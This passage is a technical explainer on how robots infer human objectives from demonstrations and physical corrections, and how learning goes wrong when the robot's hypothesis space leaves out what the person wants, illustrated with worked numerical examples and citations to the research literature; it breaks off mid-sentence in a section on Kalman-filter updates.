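# When a robot's set of possible objectives leaves out what a person wants: learning from demonstrations and physical corrections

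## How a robot infers an objective from what a person does

A robot that plans its own movements needs an objective, a rule that scores some ways of doing a task as better than others. Such a rule is hard to write by hand, even for tasks that people do without much thought. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, in which a person trades off speed, following distance, the curb, pedestrians and many other things. Although both researchers could drive, they did not believe they could write down the right trade-off. Instead, a person can show the robot what to do, or push it when it goes wrong, and the robot can infer the objective from that behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a given objective to behaviour.

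A robot can only infer an objective that it can represent, and most methods assume that what the person wants is among these candidates. When no candidate comes close, the robot's hypothesis space is misspecified. The robot will usually keep learning from the person anyway, which causes problems. Those problems are hard to understand without knowing how inference normally works, so this section describes the case where the candidates include what the person wants.

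### Features, weights and cost

A robot arm might carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, with a laptop on the way and a person sitting nearby. A trajectory, x, is the list of the arm's positions at each timestep, and there are infinitely many trajectories from the shelf to the table.

A feature is a number computed from a trajectory. In a version of this scene, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave their robot three:

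- efficiency, the sum of squared velocities along the way, which is large when the arm takes a long route in the same time;
- table, the cup's distance from the table, added up over all timesteps;
- laptop, which adds up how far the cup intrudes into a sphere around the laptop, and is zero if the cup stays outside.

Together the three numbers form a vector, Φ(x). The weights, θ, are three more numbers, one for how much each feature counts. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the cost, the quantity that the person wants kept low:

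C(x) = θ·Φ(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

So θ = (0, 1, 0) describes someone who only wants the cup kept close to the table, (0, 0, 1) someone who only worries about the laptop, and (0.6, 0, 0.8) someone who worries about the laptop but also dislikes detours. (Several of the works below use reward, which is the negative of cost, so their formulas have the opposite signs.)

Each θ is one hypothesis about the person's objective, and the hypothesis space, Θ, is the set of all of them. Bobu and colleagues use every vector of length one. They can fix the length because doubling all the weights doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. The space is infinite, but every objective in it combines the same three features.

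Once the robot has a θ, it uses standard planning software called a trajectory optimiser to search for the trajectory with the lowest cost. To infer θ, the robot has to work backwards from the trajectory.

### Learning from a demonstration

In a demonstration, the person guides the robot through a whole trajectory. The motors typically only support the arm's weight, so the arm goes wherever the person moves it. The robot records the complete trajectory x and can do its calculations afterwards.

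If people were perfect demonstrators, the robot could strike out every θ under which some other trajectory would have been cheaper. Nobody moves a seven-jointed arm perfectly, though, and a rule that strict would strike out the right answer along with the wrong ones. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, which treats people as likely, but not certain, to choose something good:

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C(x)) / Σ exp(−β C(x̄))

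The denominator sums over all the trajectories x̄ the person could have shown. For a real arm, this sum becomes an integral that no computer can evaluate exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

The nonnegative coefficient β sets how strongly cost affects the person's choice of trajectory. A trajectory that costs one unit more than another is less likely by a factor of exp(β). That is about 2.7 times less likely when β is 1, and about 148 times when β is 5. When β is 0, cost has no effect and the model treats the person as moving the arm at random. As β grows very large, the probability concentrates on the lowest-cost trajectory, and the model again describes a perfect demonstrator.

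Now the robot can treat a demonstration as evidence. It starts with a belief b(θ), a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it by Bayes' rule with β held fixed:

b′(θ) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b(θ)

The robot then rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, suppose there are only three possible trajectories, all equally efficient. A low route across the laptop scores 1 on the table feature and 3 on the laptop feature, a high detour scores 3 and 1, and a middle route scores 2 and 2. The robot has only two hypotheses, "cares about the table" and "cares about the laptop", and gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1, a person who cares about the laptop would choose the detour 67% of the time, the middle route 24% and the low route 9%. For a person who cares about the table, the percentages for the detour and the low route swap.

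When the person demonstrates the detour, the probability of the laptop hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09), or about 88%. A second detour would raise it to 98%. β sets how much each piece of input counts. With β = 3, the first demonstration alone would have raised the probability past 99%, and with β = 0, no number of demonstrations would have changed it. In the ordinary method, the designer fixes β in advance. The central idea of the later work by Bobu and colleagues is to infer β from the input instead.

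Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many reward functions typically fit the same observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir addressed this ambiguity in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods had picked one. Their likelihood has the Boltzmann form, with β replaced by a fixed parameter for how much to trust the demonstrator's skill.

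Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula in a different way. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature values in the demonstrations. They chose the one that introduces no further preferences, which has the exponential form above, with β absorbed into θ. They fitted it to about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. With sensible features, then, the approach recovers some of what people prefer, though it only modestly outperformed the fastest-route rule.

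### Learning from a push

A physical correction gives the robot much less information than a demonstration. The robot is following its own plan, x_R, the best trajectory under its current estimate of θ, when the person pushes the arm briefly and lets go. Robots that work near people commonly run an impedance controller, which makes the arm act as if a spring tied it to the planned path, so the arm yields to the push and then returns. If the robot was carrying a cup too high, it raises the cup back to that height, and the person has to push again.

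Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a robot wastes information if it doesn't learn from a person's push. People mostly push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that the objective behind its plan is wrong too.

The difficulty is that the robot senses a torque at one instant, while its features need a whole trajectory. Bajcsy and colleagues bridge the gap by bending the plan in the direction of the push:

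x_D = x_R + μA⁻¹u

Here x_R is the planned trajectory, written as one long column of joint positions. The column u has the same length; it holds the measured torques at the moment of the push and zeros everywhere else. The positive number μ sets how far a given torque displaces the path. The matrix A sets the shape of the bend. If A were the identity matrix, the one pushed point would jump sideways and the rest of the path would stay put, which is hardly what anyone means by a push. A real choice of A ties each point to its neighbours, so that A⁻¹ spreads the push along the path. Take a path with fixed ends and five points in between, and build A from the differences between neighbouring points. A unit push on the middle point then shifts the five points by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, all times μ. (Bajcsy and colleagues built theirs from accelerations, which gives a smoother bulge.)

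The deformed trajectory x_D is the robot's guess at what the person would have liked it to do. Writing Φ_D for its features and Φ_R for those of the original plan, the robot changes its weights by

θ′ = θ − α(Φ_D − Φ_R)

where α is a positive step size. Say the person presses the cup down, and this lowers the table feature from 3 to 2 while leaving the others alone. The difference is −1, so the weight on distance from the table rises by α. Height now costs more than it did, and the robot replans and carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip, after the person has let go. A push upwards would have lowered the same weight.

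The rule approximates the Bayesian update. The derivation starts from the Boltzmann model for x_D, with β fixed at one and an extra cost λ‖u‖² for the person's effort, since people would rather not push. A standard approximation of the denominator makes the likelihood proportional to exp(−θ·(Φ_D − Φ_R)), and the effort term drops out because it does not involve θ. With a Gaussian prior of variance α around the current weights, the most probable θ is exactly the θ′ above. The robot keeps only this estimate because updating a full belief over continuous weights would take too long while the arm is moving.

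Why should the step go the right way? Suppose the features are complete, so that some vector θ_H captures what the person wants, and write ΔΦ for Φ_D − Φ_R. The robot planned x_R as the cheapest trajectory under its own weights, so x_D cannot be cheaper by that standard: θ·ΔΦ ≥ 0. The person pushed in order to improve matters, so x_D should be cheaper under theirs: θ_H·ΔΦ < 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives

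(θ − θ_H)·ΔΦ > 0

The error in the robot's weights points partly along ΔΦ, so subtracting a small enough multiple of ΔΦ brings θ closer to θ_H. If α is too large, the update can overshoot.

The argument assumes that the push is an improvement. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer treatment of the 2017 method, tested what happens when it is only roughly one. The simulated robot's features were path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person cared about height but not about how near the cup came. With exact corrections, the weights converged to the true ones. With noisy corrections that also tended to drag the cup towards the person's body, the robot learned a weight on distance from the person, which the person then had to undo. Changing the weight of a feature that the person did not mean to correct is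 called unintended learning. The person had to make corrections at 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 when the robot updated only the feature that had changed most. Imprecise pushes therefore make more work for the person even when the robot has every feature it needs, but further pushes can correct the weights.

People seem to prefer a robot that learns from their corrections. In the 2017 study, ten participants, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They pushed for less time and with less force when the arm learned than when it gave way and then returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the arm's understanding of the task 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't, but they did not find the learning arm easier to predict.

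### The assumption that the features are complete

In each of those tasks, the researchers had supplied the robot with the feature that participants were supposed to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues state that they take the relevant features as given, as do Losey and colleagues. The assumption is much older than learning from pushes. Abbeel and Ng had already written the true reward as a weighted sum of known features. They also showed that if the true reward differs from such a sum by a small amount in every state, their robot does worse than the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the largest difference. This is reassuring only about small omissions, and the result concerns demonstrations, not pushes.

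The assumption enters the Bayesian update through Θ, the set of hypotheses among which the robot divides its entire belief, and it enters the correction rule through θ_H. The inequality θ_H·ΔΦ < 0 represents the person's wishes as a weighted sum of the robot's features, and if no such sum exists, the step is not guaranteed to help. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that methods of this kind implicitly assume that the robot's features can fully explain every human action. The robot in the coffee scene has features for efficiency, the table and the laptop but none for the person sitting next to it, so no choice of the three weights amounts to "keep the cup away from me".

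## What the robot learns when the wanted objective is missing

Leaving the person out of the robot's features is sometimes harmless. If they are sitting at the far end of the kitchen, every sensible route to the table keeps the cup well away from them, and the robot will do what they want with the three features it has. If they sit beside the table, those features are no longer enough. Whether the hypothesis space is misspecified therefore depends on how badly the robot serves the person when it uses the best available hypothesis, not simply on whether a feature is missing.

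### How far is too far

C* is the person's true cost, and C_θ is the cost θ·Φ(x) that the robot computes under hypothesis θ. Bobu and colleagues let C* be any consistent ranking of trajectories, so it need not be a weighted sum. In their 2020 paper, they call a hypothesis space misspecified when C* is far from every C_θ, but they don't define "far". Two costs can differ in the numbers they assign, in how they rank trajectories, or in which trajectory is best.

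Suppose there are three routes past the person. The table gives each route's true cost and its cost under three objectives that a robot might have inferred.

| Route | True cost C* | Objective A | Objective B | Objective C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 2 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Close | 9 | 90 | 2 | 9 |

Objective A has every number wrong, but it ranks the routes correctly, just as doubled weights would, so a robot that used it would behave perfectly. *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, notes that the numerical distance between two rewards can be as large as one likes even when they put all policies in the same order. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For the robot arm, a planned trajectory plays that part.)

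Comparing rankings avoids this problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats two rewards as equivalent exactly when they put all policies in the same order. Its distance between rewards runs from 0 for roughly the same order to 1 for roughly the opposite order, and unrelated rewards score about 0.5. But some errors in a ranking matter more than others. Objectives B and C each swap one neighbouring pair of routes. With B, the robot still takes the wide route, so the person loses nothing. With C, it takes the middle route, which has a cost of 2 for the person instead of the wide route's 1.

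What the person has to live with is the trajectory that the robot carries out, so best behaviour is the most useful standard here. Let x_θ be the cheapest trajectory under θ, and x* the cheapest under C*. The regret of θ is

C*(x_θ) − C*(x*)

and the space is misspecified when even the θ with the smallest regret gives the person a noticeably worse trajectory than they could have had. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance between rewards, called EPIC, and proves that it limits this kind of regret: as the distance shrinks to zero, so does the regret.

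The rest of the ranking still matters a little. *STARC* points out that the EPIC bound covers only optimal policies, and a real planner may not find the best trajectory. Regret also depends on the scene. If someone blocks the wide route with a bag of shopping, a robot with objective B will choose the close route, at a true cost of 9, when the middle route would have cost 2.

### Similar faults with other causes

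A robot can also learn the wrong objective when the right one is in its hypothesis space. Suppose the person cares about the laptop and the robot has a laptop feature, but the laptop was in another room during every demonstration. The feature was always zero, so any weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well. This is called underspecification. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) lists poor coverage of situations as one cause, and people underemphasising a feature because it is mentally or physically hard to demonstrate as another. A few demonstrations with the laptop in the way would help the robot determine the weight.

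A poor prior does its damage before any input arrives. Take the earlier example with two hypotheses, in which a demonstrated detour was evidence that the person cared about the laptop. If the designer had given that hypothesis a probability of 0.1% to begin with, three detours would raise it only to 29%, and a fourth to 75%. The robot learns slowly, but it gets there. (A prior of exactly zero is different. No evidence can raise it, so it amounts to leaving the hypothesis out of the space.)

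The person may also make a mistake. They mean to keep the cup away from the laptop, but the arm is awkward to move, and in one demonstration the cup passes right over the laptop. This makes the robot's estimate of what the person wants worse, but more careful demonstrations can correct it.

In the last case, the robot has a wrong model of how people choose. Suppose it has the right weights and is about to swerve around the laptop, but the person can't tell, so they push early. The robot treats the push as evidence against its correct weights. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examined assumptions of this sort with 60 people who supervised a robot moving objects. Earlier methods had assumed that people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from theirs, that they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary,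 and that they trade precision against effort. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, questions the assumption that a corrected movement is what the person would have chosen overall. It may be only an acceptable way out of a bad position, better than what the robot was doing.

More or better input can make up for an underspecified weight, a poor prior or a clumsy person. If the robot has the wrong model of how the person chooses actions, it needs a better model, but it can keep the same features. Neither fix helps if the hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out what the person wants. Even with unlimited perfect demonstrations and the right model of how the person chooses, the robot would learn an objective that serves them badly.

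### A push of three across and one down

Bobu and colleagues opened their 2018 paper with the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm because they want it farther from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it detects a change in the arm's distance to the table, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. It covers one point on the arm's path, next to the person, where the arm can move only sideways or up and down. The robot can learn one weight, on height above the table. Its planner also has a fixed penalty for detours, which keeps the cup from dropping straight to the tabletop. With a weight of 0, the path passes this point at a height of 10, and each extra unit of weight lowers the path by 1.

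The person pushes the cup three units sideways, away from their body, and accidentally drags it down by one. Written with the sideways part first, the push is (3, −1), and it changes the height feature by ΔΦ = −1. If the person had wanted the cup lower and had pushed it straight down, by (0, −1), the height feature would have changed by the same amount. The ordinary update, θ′ = θ − αΔΦ, depends on the push only through ΔΦ, so with α = 1 the weight rises from 0 to 1 in both cases. The sideways motion, which was most of the push, has no effect on what the robot learns.

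The robot now replans. Nothing in its objective favours the sideways shift, so once the person lets go, the arm returns to its old line, one unit lower. The person has lost the change they wanted and kept the one they made by accident. Naturally, they push again:

| Push | Weight on height afterwards | Planned height | Planned shift away from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 10 | 0 |
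| (3, −1) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

After three pushes, the cup is moving too low, so the person lifts it by three units. After this fourth push, the robot does exactly what it did at the start.

This is unintended learning. It also happened in the simulation by Losey and colleagues with a noisy person, but that robot had every feature it needed. Suppose the robot here had a second feature for closeness to the person, scaled so that each unit of weight moves the path one unit away. The first push would then change both weights, moving the path three units away and one unit down. The person would only have to lift the cup by one unit to finish correcting it.

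The earlier argument that a correction moves the weights in the right direction fails here because it assumed that a good push lowers θ_H·Φ, the person's cost as the robot's features can express it. Suppose the true cost has one more term:

C*(x) = θ_H·Φ(x) + wΨ(x)

Here Ψ is the missing feature, which grows as the cup nears the person's body, and w is its positive weight. A push improves matters for the person if

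θ_H·ΔΦ + wΔΨ < 0

This can hold when θ_H·ΔΦ is zero or positive, if the gain in Ψ is big enough. In the example, the person doesn't care about height, so θ_H is 0 and each sideways push moves the robot's weight farther from 0. Someone who liked the cup high might still accept a drop of one unit to gain three units of distance, and the robot would then learn the opposite of what they prefer.

If the accidental part of each push varies, so that the hand slips up as often as down, the weight no longer climbs steadily. But the update adds up the errors without averaging them, so the weight wanders, and its typical distance from the starting value grows with the square root of the number of pushes. Bobu and colleagues show something like this in an example from their 2020 paper. A person tried to keep a mug upright, but the robot only had a feature for distance from the table. The ordinary update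 gave that feature spurious weights, and the arm's path oscillated. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) reports that participants in the later user study had to keep trying to correct the robot when its hypothesis space was misspecified.

### Updating one feature at a time

A push on a jointed arm tends to change several features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone dragging an arm away from a laptop, which also changes the distance from the table's edge, the length of the path and the arm's posture. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) proposed a partial remedy, in which the robot assumes that the person means to correct only one feature with each push and leaves the other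 weights unchanged. Losey and colleagues later set out this approach in full.

The robot has to work out which one. Changing the weight on feature i would change the robot's best plan, and with it the features of that plan, in some direction J_i. Someone who wanted to correct only that weight, and who pushed perfectly, would change the features in the same direction. Losey and colleagues therefore model the observed change as

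P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|)

and choose the i that makes it most likely. Calculating J_i takes too long while the arm is moving, so they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The rule then becomes very simple. With all features scaled to the same sensitivity, the robot finds the one that changed most and updates only its weight:

θ′_i = θ_i − αΔΦ_i

For instance, a person pressing a cup down might change the height feature by 1 and accidentally change the tilt feature by 0.3. The ordinary update would treat the tilt as deliberate and lower the weight on keeping the cup upright. The one-at-a-time rule changes only the weight on height. If the person next straightens the cup, the robot can update the weight on keeping it upright, so it can still learn about several features during a task.

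Losey and colleagues compared the two rules with twelve participants and a seven-jointed arm. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule produced weights closer to the true ones and a better final plan. When only the height was wrong, it brought the cup's final angle closer to the ideal but left its height farther from it. In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt that they had less to undo. However, they did not push for significantly less time or with significantly less force. The study was small, and the researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

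The rule doesn't help when a feature is missing. In the (3, −1) example, height is the only feature whose weight the robot can change, so it is also the one that changed most, and the update is the same as before. Adding more features doesn't help if none of them measures distance from the person. Suppose the push away from the person's body lowers the cup by 1 and tilts it by 0.3. The rule always selects a listed feature, in this case height, so at best it limits the error to one weight.

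### Adding or learning more features

Giving the robot more features works for the person at the table, as the example with a second feature shows, and Bobu and colleagues agree in their 2018 paper that richer models are desirable. But they also argue that any model will eventually fail to capture the reasons for some human actions, so a robot will always need a way to handle input that its features can't explain. This is a judgement about the variety of things people care about, and they offer no proof of it. Still, it is hard to see how a designer could anticipate everything a person might want, such as keeping the cup away from a sleeping cat or from a letter whose ink is still wet.

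A long list of features also makes learning harder. The robot has to estimate a weight for each feature, and a push gives it little information about features that the push barely changes. Adding features therefore turns part of the misspecification into underspecification. This is especially a problem when the robot learns during a task, because it might get only a handful of pushes. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) explain in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that methods for this setting use simple functions of handcrafted features because they must learn from very little data.

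The robot could instead learn its features from data. Bobu and colleagues point out in 2018 that one correction provides very little training data compared with everything that might be missing. In 2020 they add that a robot that keeps rebuilding its hypothesis space from human data risks overfitting to the latest observations. The robot may also learn a feature badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) warns that, like missing features, features that fail to carry over to new settings can lead a robot to learn a completely different behaviour from the one the person wanted.

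Ngui and colleagues taught several neural networks a feature for avoiding a laptop, using movements that started over the laptop and led away from it. When a cup stood next to the laptop, all the networks learned to avoid the area where both objects had been, although only the laptop mattered. In another test, the robot was supposed to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because its input did not include whether the cup was open.

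## Why uncertainty over hypotheses does not show that all of them are wrong

If designers cannot give a robot every feature it might need, the robot could still keep a full belief over the weights, instead of the single estimate that the correction rule keeps, and act cautiously while that belief is spread out. Bobu and colleagues argue that such a robot would not necessarily notice when its whole hypothesis space is wrong. Its belief only measures how well each hypothesis fits relative to the others, so one hypothesis can become much more probable than the rest even if none fits well.

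### What Bayes' rule compares

The belief after an update is called the posterior. With the rescaling step written out, the update for a demonstration x is

b′(θ) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ) / Σ P(x | θ̄, β) b(θ̄)

The denominator sums over every hypothesis θ̄ in Θ, so after each demonstration the probabilities of the objectives the robot can represent add up to 1. An objective outside Θ gets no probability, however poorly the objectives in Θ explain the demonstrations.

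Now take two hypotheses and divide one posterior by the other. They have the same denominator, so it cancels:

b′(θ₁) / b′(θ₂) = [P(x | θ₁, β) / P(x | θ₂, β)] × [b(θ₁) / b(θ₂)]

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects how the odds change. A demonstration with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 under the two hypotheses doubles the odds in favour of θ₁, and so does one with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0004. If every hypothesis makes the input a thousand times less probable, that factor cancels and the posterior is the same.

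The robot would need that common factor to suspect that its hypothesis space is wrong. Saying that all the hypotheses are wrong means that some objective outside Θ would make the input much more likely than any objective in Θ does. The posterior depends only on comparisons within Θ, so it can't reveal this. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, a paper on measuring statistical evidence, makes the same point in its 2009 discussion of likelihood ratios: rejecting all the other hypotheses proves the remaining one only if we know that the model is correct.

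### Five demonstrations of something else

Suppose a robot can choose a trajectory that stays close to the table, one that avoids the laptop or one that avoids the person. It has two hypotheses, that the person cares about the table and that they care about the laptop, and it gives each a probability of 50%. The designer has fixed β at 5. The table below shows each trajectory's cost and its probability under the Boltzmann model for each hypothesis.

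| Trajectory | Cost, table hypothesis | Probability | Cost, laptop hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs the table | 0 | 0.946 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Avoids the laptop | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.976 |
| Avoids the person | 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.8 | 0.018 |

The person wants the cup kept away from their body, which neither hypothesis covers, and they demonstrate the third trajectory every time. That trajectory is improbable under both hypotheses, but it is about 2.6 times as probable under the table hypothesis (0.047) as under the other (0.018), so each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the table hypothesis by about 2.6. The probability of the table hypothesis rises from 50% to 73% after one demonstration, then to 87%, 95%, 98% and 99% after the next four.

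The robot is now almost certain that the person cares about the table, even though none of the five demonstrations it saw hugged the table and each had a probability below 5% under that hypothesis. It would also have reached 99% certainty if someone who did care about the table had shown it the table-hugging trajectory once. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the posterior alone.

Adding the missing hypothesis shows that the 99% means little. If the hypothesis "cares about their own body" assigns the three trajectories costs of 1, 1 and 0, the third has a probability of 0.987 under it. After the same five demonstrations, this hypothesis is about four million times as probable as the table hypothesis. The demonstrations were already strong evidence about what the person wanted, but the robot could not use it because none of its hypotheses represented that objective.

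(All this depends on holding β at 5. If the robot infers β along with θ, the poor fit does leave a mark.)

### Where the belief ends up

The example is not a freak result of its numbers. Statisticians have studied for decades what happens to a posterior when the truth lies outside the model, and under fairly general conditions it concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. Write P₀(x) for the probability that the person really does show trajectory x. The divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth is

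D(θ) = Σ P₀(x) log [P₀(x) / P(x | θ, β)]

with the sum over all trajectories. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every trajectory its true probability, and it grows when the person often does things to which the hypothesis gives a low probability. The person above always shows the third trajectory, so D is log(1/0.047), or 3.05, for the table hypothesis and log(1/0.018), or 4.02, for the laptop hypothesis.

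Each demonstration changes the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses by log [P(x | θ₁, β) / P(x | θ₂, β)]. Averaged over what the person really does, this change comes to

D(θ₂) − D(θ₁)

because the terms in P₀(x) alone cancel. So over many demonstrations the odds grow exponentially in favour of whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence. Here the difference is 0.97, and exp(0.97) is the factor of 2.6 from before. If the divergences had been 103.05 and 104.02, the robot would have become certain just as fast.

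The result goes back to Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended it to very large hypothesis spaces and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Its main theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that some hypothesis has the smallest divergence and that this divergence is finite, so that hypothesis can't give zero probability to anything people actually do. (With a finite list of trajectories, the Boltzmann model guarantees this because it gives every trajectory a probability above zero.) The prior must also put enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and the space must not be too complex, as measured by how many sets of a certain kind it takes to cover it.

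That last condition, or something like it, is needed. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the prior favours the neighbourhood of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, but the posterior still fails to concentrate there. The case of a robot with a finite list of hypotheses is much simpler. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, note that when the data are independent and the set of hypotheses is countable, the total probability of the hypotheses with the smallest divergence goes to one.

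Physical corrections fit the independence assumption badly because each push responds to the robot's latest plan, which depends on what the robot learned from earlier pushes. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) extends the concentration result to dependent data, but the extended result requires the average log-likelihood ratio to converge. It may not converge when a person changes how they push as the robot changes its path.

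The posterior can also fail to concentrate in ordinary problems. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to simulated data. About half the points were scattered around a flat line at zero, and the rest lay exactly on it. The model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but it contained the flat line, which was the closest hypothesis and had a substantial prior probability. As the data grew, the posterior moved towards more and more complicated curves that predicted badly. With one large but finite model, the posterior eventually settled on the best hypothesis, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. So a robot with a misspecified hypothesis space may not learn even the best of its wrong hypotheses.

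#### When two hypotheses are equally close

If several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior eventually concentrates on them, but the probability it assigns to each need not converge. Berk gave an example in which it never does.

A small change to the example with three trajectories shows why. Lowering the cost of avoiding the person under the laptop hypothesis to 0.6 makes the two hypotheses mirror each other. The person now wants the cup kept away from a cat, which is equally likely to be on either side of the kitchen, so they demonstrate the table-hugging trajectory half the time and the laptop-avoiding one the other half. Both hypotheses are equally far from this behaviour. Each demonstration multiplies or divides the odds between them by about 148, so the log odds take a random walk.

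After any odd number of demonstrations, the robot is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other, but which one can change repeatedly. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* describes similar swings for a coin when the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads half the time or three-quarters of the time, and both are wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider exact ties somewhat artificial, but with only a few demonstrations, a near tie would look much the same.

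#### The closest hypothesis can be the worse one for the person

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts what the person does, but the person cares about what the robot will do. In the earlier example, the person always avoids their own body. If the table-hugging trajectory passes right beside them, its true cost is 9, compared with 2 for the laptop-avoiding trajectory and 1 for the one they demonstrated. The regret is then 8 for the table hypothesis and 1 for the laptop hypothesis. The robot still becomes 99% sure of the table hypothesis, because the update doesn't use the true costs of the other two trajectories.

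Grünwald and van Ommen remark that the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is often of no interest in itself. In some models it is also useful for another purpose. In ordinary linear regression, it gives the smallest squared prediction error. I know of no guarantee that it is useful for a robot that plans with the inferred objective, and the example shows that there can't be a general one.

### Methods that already track uncertainty

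The three-trajectory robot is a small example of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Ramachandran and Amir. Bobu and colleagues name two other methods that maintain uncertainty but still assume that the hypothesis space includes what the person wants. Both make extensive use of that uncertainty, so they are a fairer test of how much it can protect the robot.

#### Inverse reward design

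Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, started from rewards that a designer writes down. The designer has certain environments in mind, and the written reward may go badly wrong elsewhere. They therefore treat it as evidence about the true reward. A written reward is likely to the extent that it would produce good behaviour, by the standard of the true reward, in the environment the designer was thinking of:

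P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour)

The robot inverts this with Bayes' rule to get a posterior over true rewards.

The main example is a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer's training map contains no lava, but the test map does. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior stays spread out over that weight. The robot samples a set of reward functions from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case reward across them. Some of the samples penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

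In the terms used here, the weight on lava was underspecified. The robot could represent the right objective and was right to be unsure about it. This was true even in a harder version without a lava feature, where the robot received 50 raw numbers for each patch of ground. Lava produced different numbers from grass or dirt, so some combination of weights penalised it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to do well unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They add that if the robot described the terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent the true reward well.

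Planning for the worst case protects the robot where its hypotheses disagree, but not against an error they all share. Learning can even remove the protection. Before the three-trajectory robot sees any demonstrations, hugging the table and avoiding the laptop each have a worst-case cost of 1, while avoiding the person has a worst-case cost of 0.8. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore starts by avoiding the person, which is what the person wants. The person then demonstrates exactly that trajectory five times. The probability of the laptop hypothesis drops below 1%, so a small sample from the posterior will usually leave it out, and the robot starts to hug the table.

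Bengio and colleagues propose a related safeguard, in which an AI system judges an action's risk using a theory that is plausible given the data and predicts a relatively high probability of harm. Their bounds on the true risk also require the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability.

#### A Kalman filter for corrections

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) aims to track which of a person's preferences a robot has learned. It replaces the fixed step size of the ordinary correction rule with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each estimate is and how the errors are correlated.

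With a single weight, the covariance is just a variance, v. Let H be the change in the planned feature value for each unit of weight, and N the variance of the noise in people's corrections. If preferences stay constant, each correction changes the estimate and the variance by

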